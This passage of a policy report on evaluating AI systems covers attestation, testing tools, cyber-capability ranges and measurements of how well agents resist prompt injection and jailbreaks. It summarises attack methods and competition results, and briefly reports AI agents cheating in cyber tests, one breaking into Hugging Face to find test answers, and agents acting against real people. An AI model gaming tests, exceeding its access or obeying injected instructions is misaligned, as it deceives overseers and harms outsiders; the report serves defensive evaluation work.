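The institute usually doesn't have a closed model's files, so it has to trust that the model it tested is the one that later answers customers. Hardware attestation can reduce the need for this trust. Manufacturers build a private key into some recent processors and AI chips, which can use it to sign a report about the software they are running.

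In outline, a customer's computer sends the server a random number. The server's hardware calculates a hash of the program it has loaded and signs a report containing the hash and the random number. The random number prevents the server from reusing an old report. The customer's computer then checks the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the expected one.

The hardware normally measures the program that runs the model, not the weights. The program therefore has to hash the weights as it loads them and stop if the hash does not match that of the tested version. Outsiders also need to inspect the program, or they will know only that some unknown software is running unchanged.

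Attestation covers one machine at a time. A developer could show an inspector one server running the tested model while serving most customers from a thousand others running a different model. To prevent this, each customer's computer has to check the server's attestation report whenever it connects, and the encrypted connection has to end inside the protected part of that same server.

Attestation also depends on the chip's manufacturer and on whoever has physical access to the server. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, let them extract secret keys and forge reports. The attack requires physical access, so it can't be carried out over the internet, but it is open to the company that owns the data centre, which is often the party an inspector wants to check. Attestation is therefore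 stronger evidence when someone independent controls access to the building.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists the parts of a system: the original model, any further training, the datasets, and the software libraries and their versions. Two open formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for AI components. If researchers find poisoned examples in a public dataset, an agency that holds these lists can search them and find the affected systems the same day, instead of writing to every supplier and waiting for replies.

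The supplier normally writes the list and may not know everything that went into a model it bought from someone else. Signing the list prevents later changes but does not make it complete. For a closed model, the entry for training data may be little more than the developer's name.

### How the tools compare

| Tool | Question it helps answer | Access needed | Skill needed | Maintainer | Main limit |
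|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | How well does a model or agent do on these tasks? | Prompts to the model | Python programming | AISI and Meridian Labs | Good tests take expert work |
| Moonshot | Does this application give unsafe answers? | Prompts to the application | Low with the web interface | AI Verify Foundation and IMDA | First tests suit question-and-answer systems |
| Dioptra | How much damage does an attack do, and does a defence help? | A model on the user's own machines | Machine-learning engineering | NIST | Does not suit most leading closed models |
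| Japan's tool | Do the model and the organisation meet Japan's safety criteria? | Prompts, and staff to answer questions | Moderate | Japan AI Safety Institute | Depends partly on honest answers |
| Garak | Do known attacks work? | Prompts to the model | Basic command-line skills | NVIDIA | Automatic detectors make errors |
| PyRIT | Can an adaptive attack get through? | Prompts to the system | Programming and red teaming | Microsoft | Results depend on the attacker the tester builds |
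| Inspect Scout | Why did agents succeed or fail? | Transcripts | Moderate programming | Meridian Labs, with AISI | Scanners need checking by people |
| Transect | What happened during one very long run? | Transcripts | Programming and subject knowledge | AISI | Agreed labels can be wrong |
| optstop | Have there been enough runs? | Results as they arrive | Some statistics | AISI | Saves less when few runs are planned |
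| HiBayES | How uncertain is the result? | Results for each attempt | Advanced statistics | AISI | Cannot repair a badly designed test |
| Model signing | Are these the tested files? | The model's files | Moderate security engineering | Open Source Security Foundation | No evidence about behaviour |
| Bill of materials | What is in this system? | The supplier's records | Low to read, moderate to produce | OWASP (CycloneDX), Linux Foundation (SPDX) | Suppliers may leave things out |
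| Attestation | Is this machine running the approved software? | Suitable hardware and the expected measurement | Specialist security engineering | Chip manufacturers and cloud companies | Physical attacks can forge reports |

### Why the tools come without the most important tests

A ministry can use Inspect to run tests, but the software does not come with a test of whether an AI agent could shut down one of the country's hospitals. Someone who knows hospital networks has to build a realistic simulation, decide what counts as success and try the task to confirm that it is possible. The ready-made collections are mostly public benchmarks, and it is easy to mistake a good score on them for a finding about a danger they do not cover.

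In August 2026, NIST published a draft four-stage method to help organisations design evaluations around their own goals (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). Such a method can improve a test's design, but organisations still need people who know their systems, such as how a hospital's backups work.

Good tests for dangerous abilities are often secret, even when the software that runs them is public. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, for example, uses a private set of 71 hacking tasks. One reason for secrecy is that if a task and its solution are online, a later model may have seen both in training and would then succeed more from memory than from skill.

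The content of these tests can be hazardous. A set of questions about making a virus more dangerous, with ideal answers for the grader, would help someone who wanted to do it. Tests that rely on classified knowledge might also reveal which attacks a government fears most.

Test prompts are hard to keep secret when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the prompts pass through them. An institute needs the developer to agree not to keep the prompts or train on them. The institute also has to protect the answers from the model being tested. In one case, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face to find test answers.

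An institute can help outsiders judge a secret test by publishing its method and a few retired tasks, and letting cleared experts from another body examine the rest. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a related arrangement for ordinary AI research, in which developers volunteer their models for NIST tests on hidden data in a closed environment. The program's first tasks involve image analysis unrelated to weapons, but the same approach could let outsiders take part in a dangerous-capability test without receiving a copy of it.

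### Which tools to choose

A small ministry buying a chatbot to answer questions about housing benefit should probably start with Moonshot, because its staff can use the web interface and the tests fit the product. They should add about 50 questions of their own, including some that try to get another claimant's details. If the ministry runs the model on its own machines, it can ask for signed model files. If it buys a hosted service, it has no files to check, so it should require notice of every model change and repeat the same questions after each one. HiBayES and Transect would take more staff time than a purchase like this justifies.

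A **cyber agency** has people who can program and know how attackers work. Garak gives them a quick check for known weaknesses, and PyRIT lets them turn an attack from a real case into a repeatable test. They also need Inspect if they want to measure what a model could do for an attacker. For the agency's own systems, I would put signing and bills of materials ahead of more scanners, because a supplier can introduce a fault that no set of prompts will find. Dioptra is worth the effort mainly if the agency protects systems the government runs itself, such as image recognition at a border.

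A national testing institute should build on Inspect, which would make its results easier to compare with those of AISI and CAISI. It should use Scout from its first agent tests, since it will otherwise struggle to explain its scores, and try optstop in shadow mode before letting it stop anything. The software will cost less than the infrastructure around it. AISI's June 2026 engineering guide covers what that infrastructure must include, such as safe places to run untrusted code, a way to audit calls to developers' models, and enough computing power to host the largest open-weight models. Even AISI was still changing the security of its test environment that October, after its agents had acted against real people and organisations. A new institute should have people outside the team test the isolation of its test environment before it gives any agent hacking tools.

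## Measuring what a model could help an attacker do

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do with good tools, instructions and computing power. Testers choose a model and version, write tasks, measure how well human experts do on them, give the model tools and set a computing budget. They then run the model several times, score the attempts and read the records. Their choices can change the result so much that two competent teams may report very different scores for the same model.

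### Choosing the model, the tasks and the experts

Developers save several versions of a model during training, and these can differ in ability. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure the difference precisely, but testers should still record which version they used and repeat the most important tests on the version customers get. They also have to decide whether to switch off the safeguards. It helps to test an older model too, because if it also succeeds, the task may simply be easy.

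The tasks should come from the threat model, such as taking over the hospital's network from one nurse's login. Public tasks take little effort to use and let outsiders compare results, but a model may have seen the solutions in training. ExploitBench is a public set of tasks about turning software flaws into working attacks. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it but only 39% on a version that used flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may also have been harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

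Testers can plant a weakness for the model to find, so they know the task is possible. If they plant nothing, a success is more impressive, but a failure may only mean that the network was secure.

Scores are hard to interpret without a human baseline. AISI has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025, the best models were beating the biologists' score by up to 60% in relative terms, with a score of about 61% that would look mediocre without the baseline. To set a baseline, testers have to decide which experts to recruit, how long to give them and whether to let them use the internet. Experts who are rushed or badly paid will make the model look better.

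### Tools and instructions

Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. At a minimum, they should give the model what an attacker would: a way to run commands, common security software, a clear goal and somewhere to keep notes during long tasks. They can use a simple scaffold or an elaborate one that divides the work among several copies of the model. AISI found that the advantage of elaborate scaffolds had narrowed since late 2024, but it could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important or their builders had not yet caught up with the newest models.

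Using the same set-up for every model makes comparisons fairer. Tuning the set-up for each model takes longer but comes closer to what a determined attacker would achieve, so it is usually better for judging whether a model is dangerous. Testers should tune the set-up on practice tasks, because otherwise they may build hints about the real tasks into the instructions.

### Why a low computing budget understates capability

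An agent uses tokens whenever it reasons, runs a command or reads the output. Hacking involves many dead ends, so a long attack can use millions of tokens. If the agent reaches its token limit while it is still making progress, the attempt is scored as a failure.

In 2026 AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security risks, found that evaluators need large token budgets to measure what recent models can do in cyber tasks. AISI also found that raising the token limit changed the measured capability of agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast the leading models appeared to improve. The apparent rate of improvement probably changed because newer models make better use of extra computing. An older model may repeat the same mistake until its budget runs out, while a newer one tries something else. A limit that was generous in 2024 could therefore hide much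 of a 2026 model's ability and make progress look slower than it is.

Time limits have the same effect. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to break into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. The model succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. A tester who stopped every run after 24 hours would have recorded at least six of those successes as failures.

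A test's budget should depend on what an attacker could afford. A gang that hopes for a ransom of £1 million can spend thousands of pounds on computing. Testers can also try several budgets, and if the success rate is still rising at the highest budget, they should report the result as a minimum. Giving every model the same token limit also understates what cheap models could help an attacker do, because a gang can run them more often for the same money.

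### Running, scoring and reading the records

For its December 2025 report, the UK AI Security Institute ran most tasks ten times on each model. Between runs, testers need to restore the simulated network to its original state, or one attempt may benefit from damage done by the previous one. They should also decide in advance which technical faults justify excluding a run. Otherwise they might, perhaps unintentionally, exclude more failed runs by a model they expect to succeed.

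The simplest score is whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal. This closely reflects the potential harm, since a ransomware gang that never reaches a hospital's backups has less leverage over it. Partial credit for each stage separates weaker models from one another and can give earlier warning, but a high average may hide that no attempt succeeded. For written answers, experts or a second model can grade against a marking guide. Experts cost more, but testers need at least some expert grades to check the model's grading.

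Testers read the records of successes as well as failures. AISI has found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so a pass does not always mean the model did the task as intended.

### Three kinds of test

| Kind of test | Main costs | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets and short challenges | Experts' time to write them, then usually minutes or hours of computing | Knowledge and separate skills | Whether a model can combine those skills in a long attack |
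| Cyber ranges | Months of building, then perhaps hundreds of dollars of model use per run | Whether an agent can carry out a long attack by itself | The effect of real staff, users and defenders |
| Trials with people | Weeks or months, and up to hundreds of participants | Whether people achieve more with AI than without it | What more determined people or newer models could do |

Short cyber challenges, such as finding a hidden "flag", are useful for tracking trends because testers can run the same set on every new model. On AISI's apprentice-level tasks, meant for people with less than a year's experience, models' success rate rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to an average of 50% in 2025. That year AISI tested the first model to complete any of its expert-level tasks. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level challenges and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, according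 to gentic.news.

Some sets of short challenges no longer separate the leading models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% both on short network-attack challenges and on finding and exploiting software flaws. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 94% and 85%, but it failed every time on Zero Energy. An official who had seen only the short challenges would have thought the two models fairly similar.

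In chemistry and biology, AISI uses question sets and longer written tasks, such as planning an experiment or working out why one failed. From late 2024, experts judged some models' laboratory plans accurate, and AISI later found that such plans were feasible in a real laboratory. In 2025 the best models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping to solve laboratory problems. These results show that a model can give good advice, but not that a beginner would ask the right questions, notice a wrong answer or have the manual skill to follow a correct one.

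A randomized trial can directly test how much a model would help an attacker. Researchers randomly assign people with similar experience to two groups, because people who choose to use AI may already be more able or more motivated. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can use the model. They get the same task and the same time, and judges mark the results without knowing who had the model. The difference between the groups' success rates is the uplift. For dangerous subjects, researchers can use a harmless task that needs similar skills.

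The number of participants depends mainly on the size of the effect that researchers want to detect. If the success rates are *p*<sub>1</sub> without the model and *p*<sub>2</sub> with it, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)²

The number 7.84 corresponds to the usual choice of a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting a rise from 20% to 54%, which would match the odds ratio in AISI's viral recovery study, takes about 28 people per group. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes about 290 per group, or 580 in all. If each person worked for three days at £150 a day, their pay alone would come to £261,000, and the model might be out of date before the study was finished.

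Trials are more useful for biology than for autonomous hacking because a person still has to do the laboratory work. If an agent can take over a network alone, the skill of the person who started it matters much less, and a cyber range is the better test. Trials can still help assess the parts of a cybercrime that people do, such as laundering a ransom.

### The Last Ones

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the simulated company network on which AISI had compared the model's two versions. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the test as a 32-step attack across about 20 machines in a four-section network. The attack starts after the intruder has gained access to the network and ends with the theft of data, and it would take an expert roughly 20 hours.

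The later version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts according to Yellow and 2 according to gentic.news. By the summer, four publicly available closed models had completed it, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts.

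AISI had planted a route through the network, which had no defenders or defensive software, and did not penalise agents for triggering alarms. A success therefore shows that a model can attack a small, weakly defended network once it is inside. Some real organisations have such networks, but AISI needed a harder test to find out how models would do against better defended ones.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated office network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it has no planted attack route, so a model has to discover its own.

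AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December 2026:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that building a test and passing it are different jobs, although some news reports compared those five hours with the five months it took to build the test. The fall in cost between the two models is more informative than that comparison. OpenAI released them about two months apart, and the newer one needed about 60% less money and time.

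Both Astra models did what AISI calls original security research. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its ranges before. AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for much longer.

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's framework, a model can get that rating by devising and carrying out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. Irregular, however, reported that the abilities it saw in GPT-6 Astra did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both findings could be right, since the two organisations used different targets and the models had an unintended advantage in AISI's tests.

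That advantage came from a set-up mistake that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had planned. They had no login credentials but were in effect already inside the network. The test is therefore good evidence of what an intruder could do once inside, but weaker evidence about getting in. This slightly weakens the support for the "Critical" rating, because a full attack includes getting in. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

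The network had automated security controls, but nobody was watching it or responding to alarms. The results therefore do not show whether the models could have avoided detection, kept their access or caused damage while staff tried to stop them. There is reason to doubt that they could have avoided detection, because GPT-6 Astra scored only 52% on Irregular's short evasion challenges, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

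AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same help. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards and offered a more permissive version only to approved security users.

Other features of the test may have made it harder or easier than a real attack. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which leaves fewer ways in but also less to search. The lack of internet access probably made the models' work harder. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so its failures do not prove it lacked the ability. AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". When it published them, it planned to test other companies' models on the range too.

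### How the NCSC responded

The NCSC published its advice on the same day in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which Peter Haigh addressed to every organisation, not just those that use AI. According to KBY Technologies' summary, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency called the result a significant step up but cautioned that it does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. It thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet the government-backed Cyber Essentials or Cyber Assessment Framework standards. Such attacks would probably be detectable.

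The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach similar cyber capability during 2027. It told organisations to take systems off the internet if they do not need to be there, and to install security updates on the rest within hours instead of days. It also told them to replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that they cannot update or monitor, and warned that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

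This is a sensible use of an imperfect test, because the advice is worth following even if the models would have done worse against active defenders. The NCSC admits that little of it is new. A hospital will have the most difficulty with its old machines. If a scanner's software no longer gets updates, the hospital may have to disconnect it from the internet and find another way to send images to specialists elsewhere.

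### Testing foreign open-weight models

Governments can test open-weight models without the developer's permission. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, soon after its release in November 2025. It judged the model to be the most capable from a Chinese developer at the time, but behind leading American models on cyber tasks.

| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 |
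|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.3% | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | 50.5% | 36.7% | 65.6% |
| Cybench (capture-the-flag challenges) | 40.0% | 40.0% | 73.5% |

The three models scored almost equally on general knowledge, so that score would have been a poor guide to their hacking ability. The two cyber tests also showed different amounts of progress. Kimi K2 Thinking scored well above DeepSeek V3.1, an earlier Chinese model, on one test but no higher on the other.

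CAISI also measured political censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking, which was high in Chinese and much lower in English. It also found that after a month, people had downloaded the model from Hugging Face a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1 at the same stage. Low use limits how many people a faulty or biased model affects, but it does little to prevent misuse because a criminal needs only one copy.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July, which gave defenders a few days' notice. But this early assessment included only a few cyber tests because of the way the model was hosted. The institutes' estimate of its overall cyber capability came from ExploitBench alone and was less certain than their estimates for other models.

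Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks in June. The leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). ExploitBench awards partial credit, and Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

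On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached 28.5. TechInformed notes that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so an agent that reaches step 17 has probably done less than half the work. Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

Kimi K3 is well behind its American rivals, but it can take over a small, weakly defended network. That ability matters more to a hospital than how the model compares with its rivals, since a gang can keep trying until an attempt succeeds. The institutes had switched off safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. They did not need to do so for Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

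Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October, and the weights followed in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the model matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new ranges with stronger security than the earlier ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

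## Measuring how well safeguards and agents resist attack

A capability score shows what a model could do for someone who gets its full help. Safeguards determine how many people can get that help, so testers measure them separately. A very capable model may add little to the danger from ordinary criminals if its safeguards take specialists weeks to defeat, while a weaker model with no safeguards helps anyone who asks. Hijacking also needs its own test, because a hijacked agent can forward a hospital's password-reset links to a stranger even if it is bad at hacking.

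More capable models are not reliably harder to attack. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science exam, with how often attacks on them succeeded. The scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in attack success (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

### What a test has to specify

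An attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It is of little use unless the testers also report what the attacker knew, how many attempts and how much time the attacker had, which defences were running, and what counted as success.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes these choices for a public hijacking competition. The AI security company Gray Swan hosted the competition, AISI and several AI developers sponsored it, and CAISI helped with the analysis.

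| What testers specify | Choice in the competition | Likely effect on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Attackers saw the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to trigger | Raises it, because a real attacker would have to find this out |
| Access | Attackers controlled one piece of material that the agent would read, and could not respond to the agent's reply | Lowers it |
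| Attempts and time | Attackers could try repeatedly over three weeks and watch how the agent responded | Raises it, because attackers learn what works |
| Defences | The organisers asked developers to turn off separate filters | Raises it |
| Success | In most scenarios, the agent had to take the harmful action and hide it from the user | Lowers it |

The definition of success greatly affected the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its official rate was 8.5% because an attempt counted only if the model also met other conditions, such as hiding the action. The 16% figure is probably more relevant to a hospital whose agent might email patients' records to a stranger, since the leak would be harmful even if the agent didn't hide it.

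The success rate also depended on what was counted. Participants could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for scoring. They made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was therefore 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions, and people comparing this test with another could easily confuse the two.

Jailbreak tests involve the same choices, but success is harder to define because a model may comply and still give a useless answer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) therefore measured both how often the model complied and how much relevant detail its answers contained. Public jailbreaks often reduced the detail in GLM-5.2's answers, and even a detailed answer may be wrong, so a high compliance rate does not show how much a jailbroken model would help an attacker.

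### Known attacks and new ones

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes experiments from January 2025 on agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that was among the best at resisting hijacking. CAISI used AgentDojo, a free test from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, workplace chat and banking. In each scenario, the agent gets an ordinary task and, while doing it, reads material containing an attacker's hidden instructions for a harmful one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task.

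The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and AISI red teamers then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside, so that the attacks could not be tuned to the test. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

Both measurements used the same model. Anthropic had made it much more resistant to earlier attacks than the previous version was. The 11% reflected that progress but was a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker would not need to know much about a particular workplace.

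CAISI added harmful tasks that AgentDojo lacked, such as running a program from an untrusted address or sending all the user's cloud files to a stranger. It also found that an average could hide the most serious weaknesses. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time across five tasks, but those tasks included both sending a harmless email to an outsider and running a malicious program. Running the program had a high success rate and severe consequences, so that result would matter more to a hospital than the average.

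Testing a model against a fixed list of known attacks overstates its security because developers can train their models to resist those attacks. In July 2026, CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none of them worked. It then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these better than the other open-weight models but worse than the closed American ones, a difference that its perfect score on the public attacks had hidden. The tailored test covered only one harmful task and one way of delivering the attack, so it gives a rough ranking at best.

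Jailbreak tests have produced a similar result. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, tested several leading models with fixed, known jailbreak methods, making roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. These methods succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Almost all the successful jailbreaks came from attacks that an AI model revised after each refusal.

Known attacks are still worth running because they require few resources and testers can repeat them after every update. An attack that works is an important finding because any criminal could use it. If none works, the testers have only ruled out the least inventive attackers.

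Simulated tests also miss flaws in the product built around the model. CAISI attacked OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent by combining hijacking with ordinary software flaws, and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

### What the competition found

A competition produces more new attacks than a government team can. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and that at least one attack succeeded against each model.

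Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite the low rate for Opus 4.5, attackers still beat it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and they beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. An official deciding whether to deploy an agent needs both the success rate, which measures how often attacks work, and the scenario count, which measures how many kinds of task are exposed.

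Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a Chinese open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. Testers with little time may therefore learn most by developing attacks against the most resistant model they can get, though those attacks would also do the most harm if leaked. The organisers published only 95 attacks, all of which had failed on every closed model, and gave the full set to AISI and CAISI.

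The success rates have wide margins of error, despite the large number of attempts. About 50 people accounted for 88% of the activity, so a few skilled participants could have changed the results. The organisers ran each attack only once during the competition, and many successful attacks failed when repeated on the same model. Attacks succeeded least often in scenarios built from real coding records, at 2.5%, compared with 4.8% for agents using other tools. Dziemian and colleagues think this may be because the coding scenarios looked more like the models' training data, in which case the less realistic scenarios may have exaggerated the danger.

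The results also become outdated quickly because developers replace their models. Gray Swan now repeats the competition with new scenarios, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026.

### How repeated attempts change the odds

An attacker who can send one malicious email can usually send 50. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

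1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, at least one of 50 attempts will succeed about 64% of the time (1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.64). A success rate that looks negligible in a test report can therefore make a break-in likely within a day.

Measured success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than they would if the attempts were independent. When CAISI tried each attack on its five harmful tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Independent attempts would have made success virtually certain. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan test with strong attacks, and VentureBeat gives Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface.

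| Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's five tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |

The main reason is that an average combines easy targets with hard ones. Suppose an attack works 4% of the time on half of all agents and never on the other half. The average for a single attempt is 2%, as before, but after 50 attempts the attacker has succeeded against only about 44% of the agents, and more attempts can't raise that above 50%. CAISI's average could have reached 80% in the same way if its attacks eventually worked on four of the five tasks and never on the fifth.

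Attackers who change their approach after a failure may do better than the formula predicts, though probably not indefinitely. The adaptive jailbreaks that succeeded in AI4I's test usually did so within one or two revisions, and further revisions added little. In the competition, however, successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, because many people were inventing new attacks and others could continue when one person got stuck.

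Independence matters much less when an attacker has many targets. If 10,000 organisations use the same agent and an attack works 0.5% of the time, an attacker who sends one email to each can expect about 50 successes, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If the outcomes are closely related, the actual number will often be either zero or far more than 50.

Even if 200 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Opus 4.6 scored 0% over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but attackers succeeded in most cases when the same model operated a graphical interface. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 78.6% in the table to 57.1%. A department would need the figure for the way it plans to use the agent, measured over as many attempts as an outsider could make before somebody noticed.

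### The DeepSeek evaluation

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than those based on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

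All three developers have since released newer models, so these figures no longer describe their latest ones. A twelvefold difference could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, so readers need the underlying rates to interpret it. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines. The results are therefore useful to an organisation planning to do the same, but they don't reflect any filters that DeepSeek uses on its own service.

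A more basic objection is that the US government has an interest in the result. CAISI did the evaluation under a presidential plan that directs it to assess Chinese models. When it published the findings, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A testing body under that kind of pressure can get a welcome answer through its choice of which models to compare, without falsifying anything. CAISI's comparison left out Gemini 2.5 Pro, the American model that later did worst in the hijacking competition. Including it would probably have narrowed the gap.

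Laboratories in other countries could check at least part of CAISI's hijacking result, because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and CAISI has published its improvements to AgentDojo. But CAISI also used private tests in 2025, and its current hijacking test, HijackEval, is private, so outsiders have to trust its account of those results.

Testers with other interests provide better evidence. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), from the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI, examined the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro. Attackers with little skill got past its safeguards in 98% to 100% of cases in every subject they tried, including cyberattacks and weapons. Because the model and the test were different, these results do not confirm CAISI's figures, but they make those figures hard to dismiss as propaganda.

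CAISI has also published findings that favour a Chinese developer. In its own evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) found the model cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven tests. It had committed to a set of tests before seeing the results, which helps guard against choosing the tests that make a rival look worst. The evaluation covered capability and cost, so it did not update the hijacking and jailbreak figures from 2025. UK AISI and CAISI's joint work on Kimi K3 involved a second government, but it also focused on capability, specifically cyber capability.

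Even an impartial test can compare models under different conditions. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters on and the Chinese open-weight models without any added filters. This matches what a customer would get in each case, but it does not show whether the Chinese models themselves are less resistant to attack, or how well they would resist it if a hospital added good filters.

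### How long experts need to defeat safeguards

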